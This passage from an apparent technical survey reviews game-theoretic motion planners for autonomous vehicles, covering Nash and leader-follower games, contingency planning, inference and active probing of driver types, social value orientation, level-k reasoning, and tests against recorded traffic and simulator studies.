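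The car's decision also depended on β, its confidence in its model of the driver. In the strategic game, the car overtook when β was 1 and stayed behind when β was below 0.3, because an unpredictable driver made the manoeuvre too risky. The 0.3 figure applies only to this reward function, since doubling every reward would halve it.

### When neither side leads

At a Nash equilibrium, neither side has the advantage of committing first. In the earlier highway example, the car slowed to 18 metres a second to bring the driver behind it down to 24. That is not an equilibrium, because with the driver at 24, the car would do better to speed up to 30. At the Nash equilibrium, both travel at 30. The car's reward is −720 when it leads and −900 at the equilibrium, so being able to commit first raises its reward by 180.

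The right model depends on the encounter. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) recommends Nash equilibria for nearly simultaneous negotiation, such as at a merge or a roundabout, and leader-follower games when it is clearer who commits first.

Iterated best response is a simple way to look for a Nash equilibrium. The planner starts with a guess at each side's plan, finds the car's best response to the driver's plan, then finds the driver's best response to the car's. It repeats these two steps, and if neither plan changes, it has found an equilibrium. Fisac and colleagues used a version of this method in their tactical planner in place of the response-slope term.

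The procedure may never settle. In the merge game, if both sides start by going and revise their choices at the same time, both switch to yielding, then back to going, and so on forever. Taking turns to revise avoids this loop, but every round still requires solving a separate planning problem for each road user.

In *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019) compute every player's strategy together. Their method relies on linear-quadratic games, in which motion follows linear equations and costs are quadratic, because these games can be solved efficiently. Small changes to a real vehicle's path nearly fit this description, although its driving as a whole does not. The algorithm simulates the paths that result from everyone's current strategies, builds a linear-quadratic game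 around those paths, solves it, and moves each strategy a small way towards the solution. It then repeats these steps from the new paths.

The steps have to be small because the approximation holds only near the current paths, and larger steps often made the algorithm diverge. The algorithm produces a feedback strategy for each player, which is a rule for correcting course when somebody deviates rather than a fixed list of commands. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues warn that these strategies resemble a Nash equilibrium of the original game but do not always form one, and that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge.

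The main attraction of the linear-quadratic method is speed. The strategic planner solves its game on a grid, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. If each vehicle needs four numbers with 20 possible values apiece, adding a vehicle multiplies the number of situations by 160,000. In the linear-quadratic method, the computation at each time step grows with N³n³, where N is the number of players and n is the total number of values needed to describe them all. Since n grows with N, doubling the number of road users can still multiply the computation by up to 64.

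The algorithm found a solution for a simulated junction with two cars and a pedestrian in under a quarter of a second on a 2017 laptop. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also ran it on a small wheeled robot crossing a room with two people. The robot replanned every quarter-second, starting from its previous solution, and each calculation took less than 50 milliseconds. When one person turned sharply and unexpectedly, the robot changed its path to keep clear. The experiment showed that the method could keep up with people, but did not compare it with simpler planners.

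### Settling on different equilibria

A fast solver finds one equilibrium, which may not be the one the other person expects. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues simulated three people changing places in a narrow hallway and ran their algorithm from 500 random starting strategies. Nearly all the runs ended in one of three patterns, which differed in who made room for whom, and the starting strategies determined which pattern the solver found.

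*Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Kataria, Yan and Liu, 2026) shows how a mismatch can affect physical vehicles. Two one-tenth-scale cars drove towards the same crossing while game-theoretic software controlled their speed.

| How the two cars planned | What happened |
|---|---|
| One as leader, one as follower | The leader went and the follower yielded |
| Both as leaders | They collided |
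| Both as followers | Both yielded |
| Both seeking a Nash equilibrium, from matching positions | Both stopped and stayed stopped |
| Both seeking a Nash equilibrium, one starting 20 cm closer | They crossed one after the other |

No decision took longer than 0.8 milliseconds, so computing time did not cause the collision. Kataria and colleagues attribute it to errors in the cars' estimates of position and speed, because one of the two leaders yielded in their simulation. But they also report that the centres of the simulated cars came within 2.3 centimetres of each other, much less than the width of one car, so those cars probably collided too. The cars' incompatible roles seem enough to explain the collision.

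Software drove both cars in the hardware tests, but a human driver can't be assigned a role. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) have the robot work out which equilibrium the people around it are playing and then play its part in it. They assume that people settle on an equilibrium among themselves through cues too subtle for a robot to read, so the robot has to adapt.

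In the simulations, two players whose paths crossed had two equilibria, and whoever went first did slightly better. Three players had eight equilibria. Everyone circled clockwise in one and anticlockwise in another, and the other six were the possible orders of crossing. The robot started with 50 sampled solutions. At each step, it compared everyone's actual positions with their positions in each solution, gave more weight to the solutions that matched, and followed the most likely one.

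Over 100 simulated encounters, this approach reduced costs for all three players compared with a robot that picked an equilibrium at random and stuck to it. That is a weak baseline, and the simulated people also played equilibria from the same solver. The robot cannot infer an equilibrium that its samples don't include. With three players it could replan in real time after the first step, but with five a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average.

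*A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (2020) tests a similar idea with a robot arm and a person picking up and placing objects in a shared space. It assumes that social norms and personality determine which equilibrium a person plays. With a simulated partner who could be defensive, selfish or norm-following, inferring the equilibrium led to fewer than half as many collisions as the best alternative. In a study with human participants, the robot's interactions resembled those between two people.

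Making both sides more considerate does not settle who goes first. If the car and the driver in the merge game each give the other's payoff as much weight as their own, neither has a preference about who goes first, but they still crash if both go and wait if both yield, so the two pure equilibria remain. Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, studied how the equilibrium of games with quadratic costs changes as each player gives more weight to the other's cost. In some games the equilibrium actions stay bounded, but in others they grow without limit.

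### Keeping both plans open

Planning only for what a person is most likely to do is dangerous when the second most likely action would put them in the car's path. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian in the middle of the road who may continue to the right or turn back to the left. A car that plans only for the likelier direction may hit the pedestrian. A car that plans a single path that is safe in both cases brakes hard, because either side of the road might be blocked. An experienced driver slows down a little and waits a moment to see which way the pedestrian goes.

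A contingency game represents that third option. The car plans a separate path for each possible intention, but all the paths must share the same commands up to a branching time, when the planner expects the intention to be clear. The car minimises its average cost over the possibilities, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is:

expected cost = Σ (probability of intention θ) × (car's cost if the intention is θ)

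Each version of the pedestrian also plans, responding to the path the car would take for that intention. The solution is an equilibrium between the car and all the versions at once.

A hypothetical example shows why waiting can be the better choice. Suppose the car's penalty is 0 for betting on the right direction, 100 for betting on the wrong one, 10 for stopping, and 3 for easing off and then choosing. If the likelier direction has a probability of 80%, betting on it has an expected penalty of 20. At 95%, the expected penalty falls to 5, which is better than stopping but still worse than easing off. Betting becomes the best option only above 97%.

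The branching time determines how cautious the plan is. If the branches separate immediately, the car has to bet on one, and if they never separate, it has to find a single path that works for every possibility. Peters and colleagues estimate the branching time by pretending to observe each predicted path in turn and counting how many steps it would take to identify the true intention. If the pedestrian's possible paths diverge early, the car can expect to know the pedestrian's intention soon.

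They simulated the pedestrian encounter and a highway overtake in which a driver ahead might change lanes. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often than the others, which each failed in fewer than 1% of runs. Contingency games were also more efficient than planning as if the uncertainty would never go away, but this advantage depended on re-estimating the branching time during the encounter. Always assuming that the uncertainty would be resolved at the next step worked less well.

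The simulated people followed solutions of the game for one fixed intention, so they never changed their minds. The planner also needs a list of possible intentions in advance, and its computation grows with the number of combinations across people, which is already eight for three people with two possible intentions each. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) keeps the shared first commands and uses a contingency game as the lower level of a larger planner.

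### Learned predictions and a real bus

Game-theoretic planners usually describe drivers with hand-written reward functions, although neural networks trained on recorded traffic now forecast paths more accurately. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, combine the two in a planner called BIBeR. A neural network proposes five possible paths for each nearby road user, with probabilities, and a conventional planner proposes 128 for the car. The game changes only the weights on these paths. In each round, every player's paths gain or lose weight according to

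new weight = old weight × exp(c × reward)

where the reward covers collisions, progress and comfort, given the current weights on everyone else's paths. The number c is lower for road users whose recent movements fit the original forecast better than the game's version, so the game then changes their forecasts less.

The most informative comparison is with SPDM, the planner that supplies the car's candidate paths. SPDM chooses among them assuming everyone else will keep their current speed and direction. Both planners drove in a simulator that scores safety, progress and comfort, where higher scores are better.

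| Test | Other vehicles | SPDM | BIBeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 lane changes in light to heavy traffic | Neural network | 63.4 | 70.0 |
| Random sample of ordinary driving | Neural network | 89.5 | 86.5 |
| 30 lane changes in light to heavy traffic | Fixed formula | 84.1 | 84.5 |

The game helped with lane changes among the more human-like simulated drivers and slightly hurt ordinary driving. It made almost no difference among vehicles following a fixed formula, even though BIBeR added a filter there to suit their behavior. Its advantage therefore depends on how the other vehicles respond, and no test with real drivers has shown which result is closer to what happens on the road.

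Distelzweig and colleagues also tried a neural network that forecasts everyone's paths jointly, but it lowered the score on the full set of 80 difficult scenarios from 55.6 to 49.4. They explain that a joint forecast already fixes how the encounter will go, whereas the game can still find an outcome that suits the car when the paths are forecast separately.

Panahandeh, Pirani and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning Using Game Theory*, put a Nash planner on a real electric shuttle bus at the University of Waterloo with a top speed of 20 kilometres an hour. The planner gives every road user a few possible directions for the next step, scores every combination for each of them, and looks for one in which no road user would do better by changing direction alone. At a simulated junction with three road users, it needed about a second of computing for a 5-second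 encounter. With five road users, it needed 3 seconds.

On a rainy day, a parked vehicle pulled out as the bus approached a stop. The planner steered the bus left to keep its distance and returned it to its route after passing. The planner ran in real time throughout, but this was a single encounter with no other planner for comparison.

The game on the bus also leaves out changes in speed, which a merge requires. Panahandeh and colleagues assume that all other road users keep a constant speed, and a separate rule adjusts the bus's speed to avoid the nearest one. The planner can therefore predict that a driver will steer aside, but not that the driver will slow down to let the bus go first.

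## How does a machine work out what kind of person it faces?

The planners described so far start with a model of the driver: a reward function, a value of β, or a list of possible intentions with a probability for each. Drivers differ in all of these, and no sensor on the car measures them. Engineers therefore treat them as hidden variables and estimate them from how the driver moves. A driver type is one setting of these variables, such as "attentive" or "distracted".

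| Hidden variable | What it changes in the prediction |
|---|---|
| Attention | Whether the driver reacts to the car at all |
| Aggressiveness | How readily the driver speeds, overtakes and closes gaps |
| Concern for others | How much the car's reward counts for the driver |
| Attitude to risk | Whether the driver accepts a chance of a bad result to save time |
| Depth of strategic reasoning | What the driver assumes about how the car decides |

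These categories overlap. A driver who never lets anyone in might be aggressive, indifferent to others or looking at a phone.

### Learning from the driver's reaction

A car that keeps track of driver types stores a belief, which is a probability for each type. Whenever the driver does something, the car updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

new probability of a type ∝ old probability × probability that this type would do what the driver just did

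The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the car rescales the results so they add up to 1. The last factor comes from the human model, which is usually the noisily rational formula with that type's reward function.

Suppose an attentive driver slows down with probability 0.9 when the car nudges towards their lane, and a distracted driver does so with probability 0.3. The car starts by giving each type a probability of 0.5. If the driver slows, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for attentive and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for distracted, so the probability of "attentive" rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. If the driver doesn't slow, it falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.35) = 0.125.

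Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

A belief split evenly between two types has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. In the example, the entropy falls to 0.81 bits if the driver slows and to 0.54 bits if the driver doesn't. The car assigns a 60% probability to the driver slowing, so the average entropy after the nudge is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.54, or about 0.70 bits. The expected gain from the nudge is therefore about 0.30 bits.

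The car learns nothing about which type of person it faces by watching from its own lane if both types behave alike there. If each type holds a steady speed with probability 0.95, both products shrink by the same factor, and the belief stays at 0.5 however long the car watches.

Information is useful to the car only if it can change a decision. Suppose the same probabilities apply when the car commits to going in the merge game, and the driver always goes if the car yields. The car gets 1 for yielding and 3 − 13p for going, where p is the probability that the driver fails to give way. Going is better only if p is below 2/13, about 15%. Under the even belief, p is 40%. If each reaction is independent, p falls to 25% after the driver has slowed for one nudge, 16% after two and 12% after three, so the car should keep yielding until the driver has slowed three times in a row. The third nudge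 has the smallest expected information gain, 0.12 bits compared with 0.30 and 0.24 for the first two, but it is the one that changes the decision.

### Nudging in to find out

The leader-follower planner of 2016 used one reward function for every driver. Later that year, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, gave the car two to choose between, one for attentive drivers and one for distracted drivers. Ideally, the car would weigh the value of information against everything else it wants, by planning over its future beliefs as well as future positions. That calculation is intractable, and most earlier methods had settled for updating the belief passively while the car went about its business. Sadigh and colleagues instead rewarded the car directly for reducing its uncertainty:

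reward = (entropy now − entropy after the driver's reaction) + λ × ordinary driving reward

The number λ, set by experiment, keeps the car avoiding collisions while it probes. The planner predicts how each type of driver would respond to each candidate plan and favors plans that would make the responses easy to tell apart. As in the earlier planner, the predicted driver knows the car's plan in advance.

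| Situation | How the car probed | What it did if the driver seemed distracted |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, neighboring lanes | Nudged into the driver's lane | Moved back to its own lane |
| Highway, driver behind | Braked | Braked less |
| Intersection | Inched forward | Stopped, or backed up to make room |

Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In some runs they had to watch the road and avoid collisions, and in others they played a game on a phone. Each person encountered both a probing car and a passive one. The passive car updated its belief the same way but planned only to avoid collisions.

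Averaged over the two cars, the estimated probability that a participant was attentive was 0.66 for attentive participants and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing car's estimates were closer to the truth for both groups, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). In simulation, the passive car sometimes ended up with the wrong type.

The passive car had no goal that would bring it near the driver, so the study shows only that interacting with drivers reveals more than keeping away from them. A car simply trying to merge would also have provoked reactions, and the study did not measure how much deliberate probing would add to those.

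Sadigh and colleagues' model of a distracted driver is also questionable. They learned a reward function from recorded driving, then manually lowered the weight on avoiding collisions. This describes a driver who sees the autonomous car but minds a collision less, whereas a driver playing a phone game may not see the car at all. The method probably worked because both drivers behave similarly when the car nudges into their lane.

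Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They assume that a driver's type stays fixed during the encounter, although probing might turn a defensive driver into an aggressive one. They did not test whether people accept being probed. An accurate reward function for each type may be hard to obtain, and how to probe safely remains an open problem.

### When to stop probing

An entropy bonus rewards information whether or not the car needs it. Dual control, an approach from control engineering, instead chooses each action for both its immediate effect and the information it will reveal. *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) applies this approach to highway on-ramps, where the car updates its belief about drivers' intentions as it merges. In a simulated ramp merge from *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026),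 the car is uncertain whether a driver is cautious or aggressive. It accelerates 0.8 seconds into the encounter to provoke a response. This worsens its immediate performance, but knowing the driver's type should improve its performance later. The driver yields, and the car's belief settles on "cautious".

The planner in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) still minimises expected entropy. In the paper's example, the car's first probe makes the "aggressive" type more likely. Further probing influences the intention the car is trying to measure, leading the driver to yield, and "cooperative" becomes the most likely type.

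Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, made the incentive to probe fade as the car learns. They describe the driver with a single number and keep track of the variance of the car's estimate of it. From the variance they calculate

clarity = 1 / (1 + variance)

Clarity is close to 0 when the car has almost no information about the driver and approaches 1 as the estimate becomes more precise. The planner adds a penalty proportional to 1 − clarity, which shrinks towards zero without a stopping rule. The required safety margin grows with the variance of the estimate, so the car has to be more careful around a driver it has little information about.

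One study compared five planners, running each through 500 simulated merges and 500 simulated intersection crossings. The five included the researchers' own version of the probing planner that Sadigh and colleagues published in 2018.

| Planner | Merge: success / collisions | Intersection: success / collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with clarity | 94.6% / 1.2% | 93.2% / 1.4% |
| Probing planner from 2018 | 86.6% / 3.0% | 84.4% / 3.2% |
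| Best of the other three | 92.6% / 1.4% | 91.6% / 1.6% |

The new method clearly improves on the 2018 one. The best of the other planners came much closer to matching it, with 8 to 10 fewer successes and one more collision in each set of 500 runs, and that planner finished sooner. A separate experiment supports the link between clarity and caution more directly. When Wang and colleagues kept the probing but removed the adaptive safety margin, the collision rate rose from 0.9% to 2.1%. Their simulated drivers never changed type, and no people took part.

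### Concern for others as an angle

Psychologists use social value orientation to describe how a person divides rewards between themselves and somebody else. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, brought it into driving. The orientation is an angle φ, and the driver maximises

cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

In the merge game, the angle changes the driver's scores as follows:

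| Type of driver | φ | Driver goes first | Car goes first | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Egoistic | 0° | 3 | 1 | −10 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 2.83 | 2.83 | −14.14 |
| Altruistic | 90° | 1 | 3 | −10 |

An egoistic driver prefers to go first, an altruistic one prefers to let the car in, and a prosocial one has no preference. A competitive driver cares only about doing better than the car, and would rather crash than let it in because a crash hurts both equally. Few real drivers are like that, so a planner that allows negative angles has to handle safety separately. Schwarting and colleagues do this with constraints that apply at every angle.

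To estimate a driver's angle, their algorithm tries many candidates. For each one, it predicts the driver's path from the Nash equilibrium of the game and compares that path with the one the driver took. It assigns a higher probability to angles whose predicted paths match more closely.

Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The baseline was a model in which each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes.

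| Prediction method | Squared position error, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.00 |
| Game, all drivers egoistic | 0.95 |
| Game, best fixed angle for each merge | 0.82 |
| Game, angle re-estimated during the merge | 0.75 |

Re-estimating the angle reduced the error by 25%. Some of that reduction came from modeling the interaction as a game at all. Compared with the egoistic game, the reduction was about 20%. The car also made left turns across oncoming traffic, but only in simulation. It waited for two egoistic drivers to pass and then turned in the gap that an altruistic driver opened.

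An estimated angle may reflect a driver's current manoeuvre more than a lasting trait. Calderone and Oishi describe social value orientation as a predetermined degree of cooperation, but in one of the recorded merges the estimate for the driver on the main road changed within seconds. It was egoistic while the driver kept the gap closed, became more prosocial when the driver dropped back, and returned to egoistic once the other vehicle was in. Such an estimate can still improve short-range predictions, but it would be a poor guide to how the same person will behave at the next junction.

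The timing of the evidence also matters. In a simulated merge, Schwarting and colleagues gave a driver a true angle of 80°. The car's estimate was vague while the vehicles were apart, became accurate as they negotiated the merge, and drifted from the true value afterwards.

Merging drivers were also more competitive than those already on the main road (p < 0.002). This may reflect the situation more than personality, because merging drivers are running out of lane and have more to lose by waiting.

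Later work combines the angle with other variables. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction*, also estimate the driver's personal goals, so that the car can distinguish a hurried driver from an uncooperative one. They trained a neural network to imitate the resulting model quickly enough for use on the road. In tests on recorded traffic, their car merged sooner than the human drivers had. *SocialTraj* (2025) uses the angle to guide a diffusion model, a kind of neural network that generates possible paths. The method assumes that a driver's social preferences stay consistent over short periods, which the recorded merge on Highway 101 calls into question.

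### Attitude to risk

Two drivers with the same goals may still disagree about whether a gap is worth taking. Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, represent this with a number θ, which is positive for cautious drivers and negative for those who seek risk:

perceived cost = (1/θ) · log(average of exp(θ × cost))

Suppose a driver who squeezes into a gap has an equal chance of a penalty of 0 or 10, an average of 5. A driver with θ = 0.5 treats this gamble like a guaranteed penalty of 8.6 and stays out, while a driver with θ = −0.5 treats it like a guaranteed penalty of only 1.4.

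The car cannot measure θ directly, so Chandra and colleagues infer it from how aggressively a person drives. An existing algorithm scores aggressiveness from overtaking, speeding and weaving over about 5 seconds. They simulated vehicles with known values of θ, scored them, and fitted a straight line that converts a score into a value of θ. They then used this line to estimate θ for people who drove a simulated vehicle with a keyboard.

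In a survey, 26 of 27 participants identified the more aggressive of two paths generated by the planner, so people can recognise the styles that the model produces. However, the line may not give the right θ for a real driver, because it was fitted to values from simulated vehicles.

### Depth of strategic reasoning

Level-k reasoning describes people by how many steps ahead they think about each other. A level-0 driver doesn't think strategically, a level-1 driver chooses the best response to a level-0 opponent, and a level-2 driver does the same for a level-1 opponent. Researchers usually stop at level 2, because experiments in economics suggest that few people go further. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, the model doesn't require that each side predicts the other correctly.

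In the merge game, suppose a level-0 driver always goes. A level-1 driver expects the car to go, so they yield, while a level-2 driver expects the car to yield, so they go. A driver who goes could therefore be at level 0, without having considered the car, or at level 2, expecting it to yield.

*Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (Dai, Bae and Isele, 2023) describes a car that infers a driver's reasoning level and how noisily the driver chooses. Its planner searches a tree of possible moves and adds a bonus for moves that reduce uncertainty about the driver. In tests with a single simulated driver at level 1 or 2, the car assigned the true level a probability above one half in about 86% of runs with the bonus and 81% without it. Random guessing would be right half the time, so most of the gain over chance came from ordinary driving, and the bonus added only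 about five percentage points.

The bonus also helped with lane changes in dense traffic, where the other vehicles followed a standard formula and matched none of the types on the car's list. Each figure comes from 50 runs.

| Test | With bonus | Without bonus | Cautious planner without types |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other vehicle: time to merge | 5.5 s | 7.0 s | 20.1 s |
| One other vehicle: collisions | 2% | 6% | 0% |
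| Six other vehicles: time to merge | 10.2 s | 12.6 s | 31.5 s |
| Six other vehicles: collisions | 8% | 12% | 4% |

So a rough set of types can be useful even when it is wrong, at least for getting into the lane. But the cautious planner collided less often in both tests, and Dai and colleagues suggest adding explicit safety limits to their own planner.

In *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use driver types to test a car instead. They trained simulated drivers at levels 0, 1 and 2 and searched for the combinations of driver and starting position in which the car merged badly. The level-2 drivers also had a social value orientation between 0° and 90°. The lower levels had none, because a level-1 driver assumes that the car will not cooperate. The angle did not change how much weight the drivers gave to avoiding collisions,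 so none of them would prefer a crash to giving way.

### Inferring several people's goals at once

Inverse reinforcement learning infers one person's objective from their path and treats everyone else's path as given. This is misleading when two drivers slow down for each other, because each brakes partly in response to the other. An inverse game estimates everyone's objectives together.

Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025) set out the usual form of the problem in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*. The observer looks for the objectives that make the recorded movements most probable, on condition that the movements form a Nash equilibrium of the game with those objectives. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the objectives, solves the game, compares the predicted paths with the recorded ones, and adjusts the guess. It calculates the adjustment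 by differentiating the conditions that hold at the solution, as the 2016 planner did to find how far a driver would give way.

Solving a game for every guess takes time, and some methods are hard to use on the road for other reasons. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) notes that one approach needs complete observations of everyone involved, and that a more recent neural-network approach ignores detailed map information. *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (2026) assumes that people satisfy the conditions for an optimal strategy only approximately, which allows a simple update after each observation. The update is fast enough to run at the same rate as the controller and gives a measure of uncertainty with each estimate.

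### Different explanations for the same behavior

Most inverse games assume that the people in them know each other's objectives, even though the observer doesn't. Khan and colleagues simulated two vehicles that wanted the same lane, each with a wrong idea of which lane the other wanted. Larger errors often led to a deadlock in which neither vehicle changed lanes. An observer using the standard method would conclude that both vehicles wanted to stay where they were. That conclusion fits the deadlock, but it predicts that the vehicles will continue to stay put, when either would move if it understood the other.

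Khan and colleagues therefore estimate both what each driver wants and what each thinks the other wants. (They call this "level-2" inference, but it concerns beliefs about goals, not the levels of level-k reasoning.) The richer model can describe the misunderstanding, but it also has more ways to be wrong. In their example, the initial estimate was that each driver thought the other was heading for the middle of the road. This was false, but it also explained the deadlock. One estimate became accurate when a vehicle began to change lanes. The other never became fully accurate, because the mistaken belief no longer affected anyone's path once the vehicles had separated.

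Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, meaning that the data cannot determine which of several explanations is right. It also arises with a single driver. In the earlier highway example, a driver who wanted to travel at 30 metres a second slowed to 25 when the car ahead dropped to 20. A driver who wanted to travel at 28, and gave matching the car's speed 0.6 times as much weight as reaching 28, would also have slowed to 25. The two drivers would choose different speeds only if the car ahead dropped to a speed other than 20. If it dropped to 10, the first driver would slow to 20 and the second to 21.25.

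Goals, noise and beliefs can also stand in for one another. In the merge game, a noisily rational driver with β = 0.1 fails to yield to a committed car about 25% of the time. At least three other drivers, all with β = 0.2, would produce the same figure:

| Explanation | Fails to yield now | If a crash were ten times worse | If the driver knew the car would not back off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses more noisily (β = 0.1) | 25% | under 0.02% | 25% |
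| Minds a crash less (−4.5 instead of −10) | 25% | under 0.02% | 25% |
| Thinks there is a 39% chance that the car will back off | 25% | under 0.02% | 10% |
| Fails to see the car 17% of the time | 25% | about 17% | 25% |

A car that had only watched ordinary merges could not tell these four drivers apart. If it clearly signaled that it was committed, the third driver would stand out by giving way more often. The fourth behaves differently only when a merge is more dangerous, and the car cannot reasonably create that danger as a test. It could look for other evidence, such as whether the driver reacts to a small nudge, but only if its human model includes the possibility that a driver has not seen the car.

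Some ambiguities, such as the one between β and the scale of the payoffs, are harmless because they never affect a prediction. Confusing inattention with noise is dangerous, because additional ordinary merges can make the car more confident in its estimate of β without correcting the mistake. If the car's list of types contains only different values of β, it will settle on β = 0.1 and predict that the inattentive driver will almost certainly yield when a crash would be worst.

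## Do people behave as the game models assume?

Most of the models of human behavior described so far assume that drivers choose by comparing payoffs. Researchers have tested this assumption against recorded traffic and people in simulators.

### Games and recorded traffic

Many early studies of merging considered only how traffic on the main road affects the merging vehicle. In *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*, Kita (1999) pointed out that drivers on the main road often change lanes to give way. Kita modeled the merging car and the main-road car as players in a game, each forecasting the other's action and choosing the best action for itself, and applied the model to videotaped traffic at an on-ramp. Kita's *Game theoretical analysis of interaction between merging and through cars at on-ramps* uses mixed strategies, so it gives probabilities for the manoeuvres.

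Kita concluded only that the game helps in understanding traffic at on-ramps. A researcher who is free to choose the payoffs can often make a game fit the manoeuvres recorded on video. A good fit shows that the game can describe merging, but the drivers may have decided in some other way.

Arbis and Dixit (2019) allowed for drivers' perception errors in a lane-changing game by using a quantal response equilibrium, in which both sides are noisily rational and each accounts for the other's noise. In the merge game with β = 0.2, each side would go about 38% of the time, compared with 21% in the exact mixed equilibrium.

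In *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*, Albaba and Yildiz (2020) compared level-k models with recordings of 2,168 drivers on US Highway 101 and 1,835 on Interstate 80. They trained simulated drivers at levels 1 to 3, each on a road full of drivers one level below. They counted how often each recorded driver accelerated, braked, changed lanes or held steady in each kind of situation. They then tested whether the model could plausibly have produced those counts, and treated the situation as a success unless the test rejected the model at the 5% level.

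The only baseline was a simulated driver that chose every action with equal probability. The level-k model generally did better, but its advantage on Highway 101 was not large when it used coarse categories for distance and speed. For one group of about 75 drivers, the level-k model succeeded in 50% of situations and random choice in 30%. The advantage grew when the model used continuous measurements.

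This test is lenient because it can fail to reject a model for lack of data, and some situations had occurred only three times for a given driver. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems* (2019), notes that the test cannot reject even random choice in a situation that a driver met once.

Köprülü and Yıldız (2021), in *Act to Reason*, let a simulated driver switch between levels 1, 2 and 3 from moment to moment. They used the Interstate 80 recordings to set the road layout, spacing and starting speeds, then compared simulated drivers with each other. In traffic that mixed all the levels, the switching driver crashed in 1.5% of 1,050 runs, compared with 3.9% for level 2, 6.1% for level 3 and 37.1% for level 1.

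Köprülü and Yıldız interpret the lower rate as greater realism. But Albaba and Yildiz cite a figure of about two crashes per million miles for human drivers in the United States, and each of these runs covered only a few hundred metres. The switching driver is safer than the others, but the comparison does not measure how closely it resembles a person.

### Two people merging in a simulator

Recordings also make it hard to separate a driver's choices from the situation, because researchers cannot control where the vehicles start. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, had nine pairs of people drive towards a point where two roads joined. Each person saw both vehicles from above and used only the pedals. Neither had the right of way, and they could communicate only by moving their vehicles. The researchers asked them to hold their starting speed,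 about 10 metres a second, but avoid a collision, after which they would have to wait 20 seconds.

Every trial began on a collision course. Each pair drove 11 combinations of starting position and speed ten times, making 990 merges in total. In ten of the combinations, the starting positions or speeds differed. The same side went first in every collision-free trial in five of these, and in all but one trial in a sixth. The researchers fitted a formula to the results:

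log-odds that the left driver goes first = −0.32 + 1.15 × lead − 3.41 × speed advantage

The lead is how many metres ahead the left driver would be at the merge point if neither driver changed speed. With a lead of 4 metres and equal speeds, the left driver goes first about 99% of the time. If that driver also has a speed advantage of 0.8 metres a second, this falls to 82%. For the same lead, a faster driver is less likely to go first because, when two vehicles are due to arrive together, the faster one is further back as they approach.

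These results are compatible with a game, because the convention "whoever is ahead goes first" would determine which equilibrium the drivers reach. In most trials without a collision, one driver accelerated and the other braked as soon as they gained control, so they seem to have agreed on the order before either acted. Siebinga and colleagues note that the importance of the starting positions is consistent with Kita's model.

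The results fit less well with models that use personality to explain who goes first. Researchers who label drivers "rude" or "courteous" from recorded merges may partly be measuring the vehicles' starting positions.

The drivers' use of the pedals also conflicts with many game models. They chose an acceleration, held it, and then switched abruptly to another, so graphs of their speed looked like triangles. A driver who continuously minimised the squared difference from a desired speed would produce smooth curves instead. Siebinga and colleagues call the drivers' behaviour satisficing, which means settling on a good enough plan and keeping it until it is no longer good enough.

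This is good evidence against continuous optimisation, with or without noise, but drivers could still solve something like a game each time they make a new plan. Each person also merged 110 times with the same partner, so some of the agreement may have come from practice.

### Acting on perceived risk

*Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* argues that models should go beyond both game theory and the assumption that influence runs only one way. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, built a model of this kind for the merges in their simulator. Neither simulated driver considers what the other wants. Each one follows the same steps:

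1. It plans a comfortable path at its preferred speed.
2. It forecasts a range of positions for the other vehicle from that vehicle's movement. The range widens if the movement has been inconsistent.
3. It calculates the perceived risk, which is the probability that its own plan and the other vehicle's position will overlap.
4. It keeps the plan until the risk exceeds a personal threshold, then changes the plan enough to bring the risk back down.

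The driver returns to normal driving once the risk has stayed below a second, lower threshold for a while. Both thresholds depend on traffic customs, such as the expectation that the vehicle behind should avoid the collision.

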